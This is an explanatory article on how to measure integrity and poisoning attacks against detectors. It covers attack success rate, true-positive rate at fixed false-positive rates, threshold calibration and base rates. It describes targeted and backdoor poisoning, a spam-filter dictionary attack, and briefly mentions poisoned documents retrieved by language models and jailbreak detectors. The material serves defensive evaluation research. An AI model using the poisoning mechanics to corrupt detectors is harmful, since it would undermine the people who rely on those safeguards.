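# Attack success rate and fixed false-positive-rate thresholds as measures of integrity attacks on detectors

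## Detectors, false alarms and integrity attacks

Spam filters, malware scanners and deepfake detectors give each incoming item a score, higher for items that look worse, and raise an alarm when the score passes a set threshold. An attacker may want to corrupt such a detector so that it still catches most bad items but gets wrong the particular items the attacker cares about. Security researchers call this an integrity attack and usually describe its effect with two numbers. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of the attacker's chosen items, or of repeated trials on one item, that the detector gets wrong in the way the attacker wants. The second number is the share of all bad items that the detector still catches when its threshold is set to raise false alarms on only a small share of harmless items, typically 0.1% or 1%.

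### Scores, thresholds and curves

Suppose a detector scores ten benign items and five bad ones on a scale from 0 to 1. The benign items score 0.02, 0.05, 0.08, 0.11, 0.15, 0.22, 0.30, 0.41, 0.55 and 0.72. The bad ones score 0.35, 0.60, 0.80, 0.91 and 0.97. The two groups overlap, as they nearly always do in practice, so no threshold separates them.

With the threshold at 0.50, the detector flags two of the ten benign items. That share, 20%, is the false-positive rate (FPR). It also flags four of the five bad items, and that share, 80%, is the true-positive rate (TPR). The other 20% of bad items are misses. Moving the threshold trades one rate against the other:

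| Threshold | Benign items flagged | FPR | Bad items flagged | TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 3 of 10 | 30% | 5 of 5 | 100% |
| 0.50 | 2 of 10 | 20% | 4 of 5 | 80% |
| 0.58 | 1 of 10 | 10% | 4 of 5 | 80% |
| 0.75 | 0 of 10 | 0% | 3 of 5 | 60% |

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the TPR against the FPR for every possible threshold. It starts at the bottom left, where the detector flags nothing, and ends at the top right, where it flags everything. Random scores give a diagonal line between those corners. A good detector's curve climbs steeply at the left edge, because the detector catches many bad items before it flags its first few benign ones.

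The area under the ROC curve (AUC) summarizes the whole curve in one number, the chance that a randomly picked bad item scores higher than a randomly picked benign one. The example has 50 pairs of one bad and one benign item. The bad item at 0.35 scores below three benign items and the one at 0.60 scores below one, so the bad item scores higher in 46 of the 50 pairs and the AUC is 0.92. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

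"TPR at fixed FPR" refers to a single point on the curve. In the example, the TPR at 10% FPR is 80%. Ten benign items are far too few to measure an FPR of 0.1%, since one false alarm already gives an FPR of 10%. Researchers estimate thresholds for such low FPRs from the scores of a much larger calibration set of benign items.

### Integrity and availability

Many integrity attacks work by poisoning, which means changing a model's training data or labels to change what it learns. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) surveys more than 100 papers on poisoning and its defences. In indiscriminate poisoning, the attacker tries to raise the model's errors on everything. In targeted poisoning, the attacker wants errors on a few specific items, which do not themselves need to be altered. A backdoor is a learned rule that makes the model err whenever a chosen pattern, the trigger,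 is present, such as a pair of sunglasses in a photograph of a face. The survey classes indiscriminate poisoning as an attack on availability, because it makes the model too inaccurate to use, and targeted and backdoor poisoning as attacks on integrity. An attacker can also violate integrity through evasion, which leaves the training data unchanged and instead disguises an item just before it reaches the detector.

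Much of this literature grew from a taxonomy that used "integrity" differently. In *The security of machine learning*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010) defined it by the direction of the error. They reasoned that a detector has to keep attackers away from what it protects without interfering with normal work. An integrity attack defeats the first purpose by causing misses, which let bad items through, and an availability attack defeats the second by causing false alarms, which block benign items. Their examples were a virus author, who wants the virus to pass, and an unscrupulous merchant, who wants a competitor's customers blocked as intruders.

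Barreno and colleagues used a separate axis for how many items the attack affected, running from targeted to indiscriminate, and another for whether the attacker influenced training. With two values on each of three axes, they had eight classes of attack. For example, they classed mistraining a spam filter to block a single chosen message as a targeted attack on availability.

Most later authors would call an attack that gets harmless input flagged an integrity attack. Cinà's doctoral thesis, *Vulnerability of Machine Learning* (2023), defines integrity attacks as those that push a model's behaviour in a direction the attacker chooses. The US standards agency NIST (2025) defines an integrity violation as interference that makes a system produce predictions in line with the adversary's objective. Neither definition mentions missed detections. In *Trust Under Siege* (2025), a study of Android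 malware detectors, the "integrity attack" gets a harmless app flagged as malware, which would be an availability attack under the 2010 scheme.

Conversely, Cinà's example of an availability attack is someone who lowers a spam filter's accuracy so that any spam passes more easily. Barreno and colleagues would have called this an integrity attack, because all the damage consists of misses.

| What the attacker brings about | Barreno and colleagues | Later usage, as in Cinà |
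|---|---|---|
| One chosen bad item passes | Integrity | Integrity |
| One chosen benign item is blocked | Availability | Integrity |
| Bad items pass in general | Integrity | Availability |
| Benign items are blocked in general | Availability | Availability |

The change is incomplete. Cinà and colleagues sort attacks in the newer way, but their survey's threat model still describes an integrity violation as malicious activity that evades detection. Under availability poisoning, NIST lists an attack on detectors for industrial control systems that causes real attacks to go unnoticed. Anyone comparing "integrity" results from different papers has to check which error the attacker was trying to cause.

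Raising a detector's threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses. It also makes it easier for an attacker to get a bad item past the detector and harder to get a benign item flagged. If two attacks are equally strong, one aiming at misses and the other at false alarms, a stricter FPR, which requires a higher threshold, will make the first look more effective than the second.

Both usages reflect concern about damage that nobody notices. Barreno and colleagues pointed out that users may abandon a filter they see failing, but that the risks can be greater if they do not notice the failure. NIST similarly notes that routine monitoring of precision, recall or AUC usually reveals availability poisoning, which degrades these metrics badly, whereas targeted and backdoor poisoning affect a small set of samples.

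### Why false alarms have to be rare

Bad items are normally a tiny minority of the items a detector scans. For example, a scanner with a TPR of 90% that receives 1,000,000 benign items and 1,000 bad ones in a day catches 900 of the bad ones. At an FPR of 1%, it also flags 10,000 benign items, so about 8% of its 10,900 alarms are real. At an FPR of 0.1% and the same TPR, it flags 1,000 benign items, and about 47% of its alarms are real.

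The share of alarms that are real is the detector's precision. Writing π for the share of all items that are bad,

precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR).

With π at about one in a thousand, the FPR must also fall to about one in a thousand before real alarms are as common as false ones. Raising the TPR hardly helps. If the scanner caught all 1,000 bad items at an FPR of 1%, its precision would rise only from 8% to 9%.

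People tend to ignore the base rate, π, when they judge a test by how often it is right, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied this point to software that searches computer logs for break-ins. His opening example is a medical test that is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people. If the disease affects one person in 10,000, a patient who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

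Axelsson's computer example was a small site with a few tens of workstations that writes a million log records a day. He assumed two intrusions a day, each touching ten records, so that one record in 50,000 belongs to an intrusion. Even a detector that never missed would need an FPR of 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. With a TPR of 70%, which Axelsson thought more realistic, 58% of alarms would be real at the same FPR. At an FPR of 1 in 1,000, at most about 2% would be real, even with perfect detection. He expected that the person on duty would learn to ignore the alarms at that rate, even if there were few enough to check every one.

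Axelsson acknowledged that he had no good counts of real intrusions, but his conclusion does not depend much on his guesses. If intrusions were ten times as frequent as he assumed, precision at an FPR of 1 in 1,000 would still be only about 17%. In the journal version of the argument, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, he again called the false alarm rate the limiting factor for such systems. More than twenty years later, false alarm rates were still too high. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, put most machine-learning intrusion detectors at around 1 in 100, with rare exceptions reaching 1 in 1,000.

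The FPR a detector can tolerate depends on how many benign items it processes and what happens to the ones it flags, so neither 0.1% nor 1% is safe in general. On Axelsson's figures, both rates would make a detector useless for monitoring logs. A mail filter that moves suspect messages to a junk folder might tolerate 0.1%, since a mistake there does little harm and the user can undo it.

### What accuracy and AUC leave out

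Accuracy, the share of all items a detector gets right, is nearly useless when bad items are rare. On the traffic above, a detector that flags nothing classifies 1,000,000 of 1,001,000 items correctly, or 99.90%. That is slightly more than the detector with a TPR of 90% at an FPR of 0.1%, which classifies 999,900 correctly, or 99.89%.

Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, list poorly chosen performance measures among ten common pitfalls. They examined 30 papers from leading security conferences and found at least three of the pitfalls in every one. Their first example of a bad measure is accuracy on its own, but they also caution against relying on the ROC curve. Using an artificial dataset with one malicious item for every hundred benign ones, they drew a ROC curve that looks excellent for a detector whose precision is too low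 for many security uses. The curve is correct, but it does not take the base rate π into account, and the part that determines precision is squeezed against the left edge, where it is hard to read.

The AUC has the same problem, but worse, because it averages the TPR over every FPR from 0 to 100%. FPRs up to 0.1% make up a thousandth of that range. If poisoning cut a detector's TPR from 100% to zero at those FPRs and left the rest of the curve unchanged, the AUC would fall by 0.001.

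Two invented detectors show how AUC can mislead about performance at low false-positive rates. The first catches 10% of bad items with no false alarms and guesses on the rest. Its AUC is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55, barely above chance, but its TPR at 0.1% FPR is about 10%, and nearly all of those catches are certain. The second ranks everything perfectly, except that 2% of benign items score higher than any bad item. Its AUC is 0.98, but a threshold that allows only 0.1% or even 1% false alarms has to be higher than every bad item's score, so its TPR at both levels is zero. Someone choosing by AUC would still choose the second detector.

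In privacy research, a membership inference attack is an attempt to determine whether a particular record was in a model's training data. The attack is a detector that scores records, and its positives are the members of the training set. A high TPR therefore benefits the attacker, unlike in a spam filter, where it benefits the defender. Until a few years ago, most researchers judged these attacks by AUC or by accuracy on a balanced set of members and non-members. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) argued that researchers should instead report the TPR at a low FPR, as was already typical in many areas of computer security.

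Part of Carlini and colleagues' case was a thought experiment about two attacks. The first identifies a known 0.1% of users with certainty and flips a coin for everyone else. The second is right 50.05% of the time about any given user. Both have the same balanced accuracy, but only the first can harm anyone, because it is certain about some users. Carlini and colleagues put the first attack's AUC at about 51%, but it works out to 50.05%, which makes the AUC look even less informative than they claimed.

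The other part was an experiment on a simple attack that guesses "member" when the model's loss on a record, a measure of its error, is low. Against an image classifier with 92% test accuracy, the attack had a balanced accuracy of about 60%, but its TPR at 0.1% FPR was zero. On the 1% of images with the lowest loss, where its guesses should have been most reliable, it was right about 48% of the time. On the 1% with the highest loss it was right every time, so it could reliably identify images that were not in the training data, but almost none that were.

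The choice of measure also changed the ranking of attacks. On the same kind of model, one older method had a balanced accuracy of only 53.5%, well below that of the loss-based attack. But it reached a TPR of 2.2% at 0.1% FPR because it made confident guesses only about unusual records. Carlini and colleagues' new attack, LiRA, reached 8.4%. They also asked researchers to publish the whole ROC curve on logarithmic axes, which make the low-FPR end readable, and treated the TPR at a fixed FPR as an optional summary.

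They preferred the TPR and FPR to precision because neither rate depends on how common members are, which is often unknown. This makes results portable between datasets, but it leaves out the base rate, which Axelsson's argument depends on. Recent work has started to include it again.

Privacy researchers still report the TPR at low FPR. Jebreel and Sánchez (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, report this measure and add precision for populations in which at most 10% of records are members. They object that earlier studies set the threshold using the target model's own labelled data, which a real attacker would not have. When they instead used stand-in models that the attacker could train, the FPR drifted from its intended value, and near-perfect precision often fell substantially. The records that LiRA singled out at extremely low FPRs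 also changed considerably between training runs. *On Reliability of Efficient Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* (2026) also treats TPR and FPR as the usual measures, and warns that a reliable TPR at low FPR requires a great many observations. These findings are not a reason to return to accuracy, but they show that the reliability of a TPR quoted at 0.1% FPR depends on how the threshold was set.

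### Why researchers report both numbers

The true-positive rate at a fixed false-positive rate and the attack success rate are each easy to misread without the other. The true-positive rate describes a detector's general performance, which an integrity attack is designed to leave unchanged. The attack success rate covers only the items the attacker chose.

An attack that makes a detector flag nothing or flag everything is an availability attack, whatever its ASR, because it has broken the detector. If the detector flags nothing, an attacker who wants to evade it has an ASR of 100%, but the TPR is zero and the operator would soon notice that the alarms had stopped. An attacker who wants a rival's mail blocked also has an ASR of 100% if the detector flags everything, and the operator would notice that about as quickly.

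If researchers hold the FPR fixed by resetting the threshold for the poisoned detector, the TPR reflects general harm from both missed bad items and extra false alarms. For example, if poisoning raises the scores of benign items in general, the threshold has to rise to keep false alarms at 1%, and more bad items then fall below it. The denial-of-service attack in *Trust Under Siege*, which is meant to ruin the detector as a whole, lowers the TPR in this way.

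An unchanged TPR is not evidence that an attack has failed. Suppose a test set holds 1,000 bad items, the detector used to catch 900 of them, and poisoning makes it miss exactly one of those 900. The TPR drops from 90.0% to 89.9%, a difference that could easily come from retraining the same model with a different random seed. A backdoor may not change the TPR at all, since an ordinary test set contains no items that carry the trigger.

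The mathematics of targeted poisoning has the same two parts. Cinà and colleagues write the attacker's problem as choosing the changes to the poisoned examples, δ, so as to minimise

L(V, θ*) + L(Vₜ, θ*),

where θ* stands for the model's parameters after training on the clean and poisoned data together. The first term is the model's error on ordinary validation items, V, with their correct labels. The second is its error on the target items, Vₜ, measured against the labels the attacker wants them to have. A low second term alone would describe a model that gives the attacker the desired answers and may be wrong about much else. A low first term alone would describe a good detector. The attacker needs both, and so a researcher who wants to know whether the attack worked has to measure both: the ASR for the target items, and for everything else a general measure such as the TPR at a fixed FPR.

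Both figures need a baseline from a clean model, meaning the same detector trained without poisoned data. Researchers count attack success in several ways, but any ASR for evasion includes items that would have got through anyway. If the clean model has a TPR of 60% at 0.1% FPR, it already misses 40% of ordinary bad items without an attack, so an ASR of 45% on similar items shows only a small effect. If the clean model's TPR is 99% at the same FPR, an ASR of 45% would mean that the attack had raised the chance of getting through from 1% to 45%.

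## Setting a threshold for a 0.1% or 1% false-positive rate

To set a threshold for a chosen FPR, researchers need only benign items. They score a large set of them and put the threshold where the permitted share of the scores lies above it. Li, Chakraborty and Tewari (2026), in *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination*, spell out the rule for detectors of machine-written text, and it works for any detector that produces a score:

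1. Finish training the detector and fix every step that affects its scores.
2. Score m benign items that played no part in training. These are the calibration set.
3. Multiply m by the target FPR, α, and round down. The result, k, is the number of calibration items that may score above the threshold.
4. Sort the scores and take the (k + 1)th highest as the threshold. The detector flags an item only if it scores strictly higher.
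5. Leave the threshold alone, and measure the FPR on fresh benign items and the TPR on bad ones.

With 4,000 calibration items and a target of 1%, k is 40 and the threshold is the 41st highest score. For 0.1%, k is 4 and the threshold is the fifth highest.

Malicious items are used only in the last step. Berlin (2026), in *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production*, considers this a practical advantage because attackers keep changing their methods, while benign traffic is plentiful and comparatively stable.

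The calibration set has to be separate from the training data because a detector tends to score the benign items it was trained on lower than new ones. A threshold set on those training items would be too low and cause extra false alarms. The calibration set has to be separate from the test data too, or the measured FPR will match the target by construction. *FARE* (Yao and Juarez, 2026) presents a detector that checks whether an image came from a particular image generator. It uses 100,000 of the generator's images for training, 10,000 for calibration and another 10,000 for testing.

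### How far the true rate can be from the target

Suppose a detector raises 40 false alarms on 4,000 fresh benign items, for a measured FPR of 1%. Another 4,000 items would have given a slightly different count. If the items are independent, the count follows a binomial distribution, and the 95% interval for the true FPR runs from about 0.7% to 1.4%. With 4 false alarms, the measured FPR is 0.1% and the interval runs from about 0.03% to 0.26%, so the true rate could be less than a third of the measured rate or more than twice as high.

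100 benign items are too few to set or check a threshold for a 0.1% false-positive rate (FPR), because a single false alarm is already 1%. If there are no false alarms, the true FPR is probably below about 3%, since a detector with a 3% FPR would produce none about 5% of the time. Even 1,000 items are too few. *MEMSAD* (2026), a study of a detector for poisoned entries in an AI agent's memory, gives a 95% interval of 0 to 0.4% for a test with no false alarms in 1,000 items, so the true rate could still be above 0.1%.

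The relative precision depends almost entirely on the number of false alarms. For a small rate p measured on n items, the 95% interval extends about 2√(p/n) on either side. Setting this equal to rp, where r is the tolerated relative error, gives Berlin's planning rule, n ≈ 4/(r²p). The expected number of false alarms, np, is then 4/r², whatever the target:

| Relative error | False alarms needed | Benign items for 1% | Benign items for 0.1% |
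|---|---|---|---|
| ±50% | 16 | 1,600 | 16,000 |
| ±25% | 64 | 6,400 | 64,000 |
| ±10% | 400 | 40,000 | 400,000 |

The threshold is also uncertain, because a different calibration set would have produced a different one. Yao and Juarez calculated the size of this effect for a nominal FPR of 0.1%, using the tenth highest of 10,000 calibration scores as the threshold. If benign scores are independent and have no ties, the true FPR at that threshold follows a beta distribution and lies between 0.048% and 0.171% for 95% of calibration sets. A test on another 10,000 benign images adds its own sampling error. With both errors, a correctly built detector with a nominal FPR of 0.1% could easily raise anywhere from 3 to 20 false alarms in such a test.

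*NormDetect* (Cui, Meng and Tang, 2026) compared 18 detectors of machine-written web text at a nominal FPR of 0.1%. Each threshold was set on 3,000 human-written documents, of which only three could score above it, and then checked on 7,521 others. With the main pair of scoring models, the detectors flagged between 2 and 26 of the 7,521, or 0.03% to 0.35%. With three calibration documents above each threshold, chance alone would produce counts from roughly 2 to 24, so this spread is little evidence that the detectors differ in quality.

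A difference in the actual FPR can change the TPR. Fast-DetectGPT caught 60.3% of the machine-written documents, compared with 55.5% for Cui and colleagues' own detector, but it also flagged 21 human documents, compared with 8 for theirs. When they lowered their threshold until their detector also flagged 21, the two TPRs were within a percentage point of each other. A change in TPR of a few points after poisoning could also come from a difference in the actual FPR, so a TPR "at 0.1% FPR" should be reported with the FPR measured in the test.

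### The smallest calibration set for a guarantee

The procedure above gives an FPR that is right on average but exceeds the target about half the time, so an operator may want a stronger guarantee. In *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, Tong, Feng and Li (2016) simulated 1,000 datasets with a target of 5% and found that only about half of the thresholds had a true FPR below it. Choosing the threshold by cross-validation did no better. The target is exceeded more often when k is small. With 4,000 items and a target of 0.1%, the threshold's true FPR is above 0.1% about 63% of the time.

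The most cautious threshold a calibration set can supply is its highest score. Let q be the score that a share α of all benign items exceed. The true FPR is above α only if the threshold is below q. For the highest of n calibration scores to be below q, all n of them must be, and each is below q with probability 1 − α. So the chance that the true FPR exceeds α is

(1 − α)ⁿ.

For 95% confidence, (1 − α)^n must be at most 0.05, so n must be at least log 0.05 / log(1 − α). This is 299 benign items for a target of 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. Deng (2026), in *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection*, applied the formula to factory inspection, where 150 images of defect-free products were available for calibration. Even with the highest score as the threshold, 150 images give only 78% confidence that the FPR is at most 1%. The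 lowest upper bound on the FPR that they can give at 95% confidence is 1.98%.

With more items, the threshold can be lower than the maximum. Tong and colleagues sort the n calibration scores from lowest to highest and ask how likely it is that the score at rank r is below q. That happens only if at least r of the n scores are below q, so the probability is

v(r) = Σ C(n, j) (1 − α)ʲ αⁿ⁻ʲ, summed over j from r to n.

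Their rule picks the smallest r for which v(r) is at most a chosen tolerance, such as 5%. When r = n, the threshold is the highest score and the sum reduces to (1 − α)ⁿ. The approach is called Neyman-Pearson classification, after the statisticians who studied how to minimise one kind of error while capping the other. *VoteAlign* (2026) applies the rule to a detector of images that an attacker has subtly altered to fool a classifier.

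A guarantee costs some detection, because it needs a higher threshold. The cost shrinks as the calibration set grows:

| Calibration items | Target FPR | Scores above the threshold, simple rule | Scores above the threshold, 95% guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 1% | 40 | 29 |
| 4,000 | 0.1% | 4 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 10 | 4 |
| 100,000 | 0.1% | 100 | 83 |

With 4,000 items and a target of 0.1%, the operator has to use the highest score as the threshold. The true FPR at that threshold averages 0.025%, so the detector misses any bad items that score below it but above the threshold that would give a true FPR of 0.1%.

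Some papers give a weaker guarantee that sounds similar. *Towards Computational Provenance* (2026), which looks for hidden signals in generated text, sets its threshold at the highest of 512 benign scores. A future benign item then exceeds the threshold with probability at most 1/513, or about 0.2%, averaged over all the calibration sets that might have been drawn. For the set actually drawn, 512 items support only the claim that the FPR is below 0.58%, at 95% confidence.

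All these results assume that the calibration items and the future benign items are independent draws from the same population. Tong and colleagues list this assumption as a limitation of their rule. Deng adds that images from one production batch may be too alike to count as separate items. Similarly, 4,000 emails made up of 40 newsletters in 100 near-identical copies each would be closer to 40 items than to 4,000.

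The guarantee does not depend on how the detector was trained. It holds even for a poisoned detector, provided that the calibration data are clean and were not used in training. Poisoning can therefore ruin a detector's TPR without raising its FPR, if the detector is properly recalibrated afterward.

### Which threshold to use after poisoning

After poisoning a detector in an experiment, a researcher can keep the clean model's threshold, set a new one on clean benign data, or set a new one on data that the attacker has also contaminated. This choice can make the results look very different. In an invented example, the clean model has a threshold of 0.90, which gives an FPR of 1% and a TPR of 90%. Poisoning then raises the scores of many benign items but not those of bad items.

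| Detector and threshold (invented figures) | Threshold | True FPR | TPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean model | 0.90 | 1% | 90% |
| Poisoned, clean model's threshold | 0.90 | 4% | 90% |
| Poisoned, recalibrated on clean benign data | 0.96 | 1% | 70% |
| Poisoned, recalibrated on contaminated data | 0.98 | 0.5% | 55% |

The second and third rows describe the same damaged model. With the old threshold, the damage appears only as extra false alarms, so a paper that reported only the TPR would show no effect. The new threshold brings the FPR back to 1% but lowers the TPR by 20 points.

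For the last row, suppose 50 of the 10,000 items in the calibration set are bad but labelled as benign, and all 50 score above 0.98. If the threshold leaves 100 scores above it, 50 of them belong to those bad items and only 50 to benign ones. The calibration set gives an FPR of 1%, but the true rate is about 0.5%, and the detector misses more bad items than it needs to. *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision* (2021) analyses this problem for ordinary labelling mistakes. It shows that Tong and colleagues' rule becomes too conservative, and corrects it by using a lower-ranked score as the threshold.

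However, an attacker's items may not necessarily behave like ordinary mistakes. If the poisoned model has learned to give them low scores, they will hardly move the threshold. Contamination can even lower the threshold. If half of the calibration set consisted of extra benign items with very low scores, a threshold that flagged 1% of the whole set would flag 2% of the genuine half. The direction of the error therefore depends on what the attacker added. A study that recalibrates on contaminated data, as a filter that learns from live traffic might, also has to measure the true FPR on clean data.

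The choice of threshold also changes the ASR. If a bad item scores 0.93 on the poisoned model in the example, the detector flags it at the old threshold of 0.90 but lets it through at the recalibrated 0.96, so the attack counts as a success only in a study that recalibrates. If the attacker instead wants a benign item flagged, a score of 0.93 is enough at the old threshold but not at the recalibrated one.

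Recalibrating on clean benign data is the better way to compare a poisoned model with a clean one, since both then have the same false-positive rate. It also removes a harmless effect of retraining, which Berlin points out tends to change a model's raw scores even without an attack. His method therefore recalibrates every new release. If every item's score rose by 0.05, the detector would be as good as before, but at the old threshold it would seem worse at avoiding false alarms and better at catching bad items.

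The old threshold is still worth testing, because it shows what an operator would see after retraining the model without changing the threshold. A rise in false alarms can be the first sign of an attack. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (2010) proposed a defence for a detector that keeps learning from incoming traffic, in which the operator tracks the FPR on held-out benign data and turns off learning if the rate gets too high. Its experiments used 500 held-out items, which is enough to notice a jump to several percent but not a rise from 0.1% to 0.3%.

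If an attack doesn't change the detector, the threshold doesn't need recalibrating. *Prevented is Not Protected* (2026) tests detectors that inspect the documents a language model has retrieved to answer a question, some of which an attacker has planted. It sets the threshold on clean document sets at a nominal FPR of 1% and keeps it the same however many documents are planted. With one planted document, two of the six scores separated poisoned from clean sets almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.999. With five, their AUC fell to 0.46, slightly worse than guessing. Adjusting the threshold would not have helped much, since even at a nominal FPR of 20% no detector caught more than 4 of 96 successful attacks.

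### Tied and coarse scores

Many detectors can produce only a limited number of scores. A random forest of 100 decision trees that scores a file by counting votes has 101 possible scores, from 0 to 100. Suppose 0.4% of benign files get all 100 votes and another 1.2% get 99. The detector can run at an FPR of 0.4% or 1.6%, but nothing in between, and the only way to keep the FPR below 0.1% is to flag nothing.

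Flagging only scores strictly above the threshold preserves the FPR guarantee when scores are tied, as both Deng and *VoteAlign* prove, but the resulting FPR may be well below the target. Also flagging scores equal to the threshold could push the FPR far above the target if many benign items are tied there.

Ties are especially common among the highest scores, where thresholds for low FPRs fall. Berlin tested his method on credit card fraud and chose a simple logistic regression over boosted decision trees because the trees' scores bunched together at an FPR of around 0.1% and could not be told apart below that.

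Some software draws a straight line between two attainable points on the ROC curve to report a TPR at exactly 1% FPR, a result that no single threshold produces. *CrisisFake* (2026), a benchmark for detecting machine-written disaster posts, avoids this by choosing only among thresholds that the calibration data can produce and reporting the threshold as undefined if none meets the target. Which thresholds are attainable matters particularly when comparing a clean model with a poisoned one. If ties hold the clean model to an FPR of 0.4% while the poisoned one reaches 0.9%, both satisfy a 1% limit, but the poisoned model's higher FPR gives it an advantage that could hide a real loss in TPR.

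### Thresholds chosen on the test data

Researchers often score the benign and bad test items, draw the ROC curve, and read off the TPR at a 1% FPR. This measures how well the scores separate those items. An operator cannot choose a threshold that way, because the items the detector will score in use are not yet available.

Cui and colleagues set thresholds using the calibration documents and, separately, using the human test documents. With thresholds from the calibration documents, Fast-DetectGPT had a higher TPR than their detector, as described above. With thresholds from the test documents, their detector had the higher TPR at every FPR from 0.05% to 1%, by as much as 11 points at the lowest FPRs. Both results are correct, but a website could have used only the thresholds from the calibration documents.

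With enough benign data and no drift, the measured false-positive rate is close to the target. Berlin fitted his calibration on 59,706 legitimate card transactions and tested it on 139,315 others from the same dataset. For targets of 1% and 0.1%, the measured rates were 1.023% and 0.1005%.

Other choices can leak information from the test in the same way. In *Prevented is Not Protected*, one score ranked every poisoned set of documents as less suspicious than the clean ones once the attacker had planted five documents. Reversing the score would have given perfect detection, but the paper did not reverse it, because a defender would need to have seen the attack to know to do so.

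### When benign data change

A large calibration set does not help if later benign items differ in kind from the ones in it. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, tested detectors for jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a language model break its safety rules. They set thresholds for a nominal FPR of 5% on 200 harmless prompts from a curated collection. One detector then flagged 12% to 27% of harmless prompts from real users, depending on the language model it was monitoring. Sampling error from a calibration set of 200 prompts could explain an FPR of up to about 9%, but not 12% or more. Recalibrating on real users' prompts brought the FPR back to about 5% but lowered the share of jailbreaks caught, for example from 97% to 57% on one model.

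Nobody had poisoned that detector, but its figures follow the same pattern as the invented example. The pattern is even starker in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026), which trained a neural network to recognise malicious Windows programs from their raw bytes. At a fixed threshold, the network flagged 0.09% of harmless programs built with familiar development tools but 29.9% of those built with a set of tools absent from its training data. With a threshold strict enough to bring the FPR down to 1% on programs built with the unfamiliar tools, it caught no malware. A different model, which used features of the files' structure, still caught 99.2%.

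An experimenter who sees such a change after retraining on poisoned data has to rule out drift before attributing the change to the poison. The simplest check is to run the clean model on the same fresh items, since drift would affect both models.

Drift can also make a detector look worse than it is. *IdeaLens* (Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues, 2026) set a threshold for a 1% FPR on about 80,000 human-written web documents, enough to make sampling error small. On a range of other benchmarks, that threshold gave an average FPR of 0.6% and a TPR of 91.1%. With the threshold loosened to give a true 1% FPR on those benchmarks, the TPR would be at least as high.

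Calibrating on several kinds of benign data helps keep the false-positive rate near its target. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) tests a method that uses a hidden watermark to recognise text from a particular language model. For one model, a threshold set on text from the unwatermarked version flagged 0.9% of that text, just under the 1% target, but 4.7% of human writing and 4.1% of text from another family of models. Calibrating on four sources kept the false-positive rate near 1% on each and lowered TPR modestly.

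### Groups with far more false alarms than average

Some people can have a much higher FPR than the overall rate of 1%. If 95% of a mail filter's users have an FPR of 0.5% and the other 5% have an FPR of 10.5%, the overall FPR is 1%, assuming everyone gets the same amount of mail.

Cui and colleagues looked for such differences by testing each detector separately on eight kinds of human text, including news, recipes and Reddit posts. They required the upper 95% confidence limit of the FPR to be at most 1% for every kind. Fast-DetectGPT failed on poetry and Reddit posts. Most kinds had 1,000 documents, so a detector could pass with at most four false alarms on each of those kinds. A detector with a true FPR of 0.4%, four times the nominal 0.1%, could therefore still pass. Confirming an FPR of at most 0.1% for each kind would take at least 2,995 documents of that kind, and that number would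 be enough only if the detector flagged none of them.

Moving a single threshold cannot remove these differences. *Amplifying, Not Learning* (2026) proves this for detectors of machine-written text whose scores rise with how typical a text is in the same way for every group of human writers. At a fixed detection rate, people who write more typical prose get more false alarms, and only changing what the score measures can make the false-alarm rates equal.

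The proof covers rules that ignore which group an item belongs to. An operator who knows the group can set a separate threshold for each one, but each threshold then needs its own calibration set. Separate thresholds can also reduce detection. Cui and colleagues tested a method that sets one for each range of text lengths, and it caught 46.7% of machine-written documents, compared with 50.5% for the same score with a single threshold.

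An integrity attack can create such a group deliberately. Suppose one company sends 0.1% of all legitimate mail, and poisoning makes a spam filter block all of it. At the old threshold, the overall FPR rises from 1% to about 1.1%, which is within the sampling error of a test on 4,000 messages. Recalibrating the threshold brings the FPR back to 1% with hardly any loss in TPR, but the company's mail may remain blocked. The damage appears only in the FPR for that company's messages, which is the attacker's ASR.

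## Spam filters and network monitors that learn from poisoned data

Setting a detector's threshold on clean benign items keeps false alarms near the target rate even if the detector is poisoned. In 2008, researchers attacked two systems that did not set their thresholds this way, so the attacker's data could change the rate of false alarms. One was a spam filter with fixed cut-offs, and the other was a network monitor that calculated its threshold from the same traffic it learned from.

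### A spam filter with two cut-offs

SpamBayes is a free spam filter that learns from mail its users have sorted. It scores each word by how often the word appears in spam and in legitimate mail, then combines the scores of up to 150 of the most informative words into a message score between 0 and 1. It labels messages scoring 0.15 or less as legitimate, those above 0.9 as spam, and the rest as "unsure".

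*Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) studied an attacker who sends mail that the victim correctly labels as spam and then uses to train the filter. The broad version, called the dictionary attack, fills these messages with tens of thousands of ordinary words. The filter learns to treat those words as signs of spam, so it gives higher spam scores to legitimate mail that contains them.

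The raw score of a word w is

P(w) = s(w) / (s(w) + h(w)),

where s(w) is the share of spam messages in the training set that contain w, and h(w) is the share of legitimate messages that do. Suppose there are 5,000 messages of each kind, and a rare word appears in 20 legitimate messages and one spam message. Its score is 0.05. If 101 attack messages contain the word, its score rises to 0.83. A common word that appears in 2,000 legitimate messages and 500 spam messages moves only from 0.20 to 0.23. Any particular rare word seldom turns up in new mail, but as Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, point out, a new message is quite likely to contain several of them.

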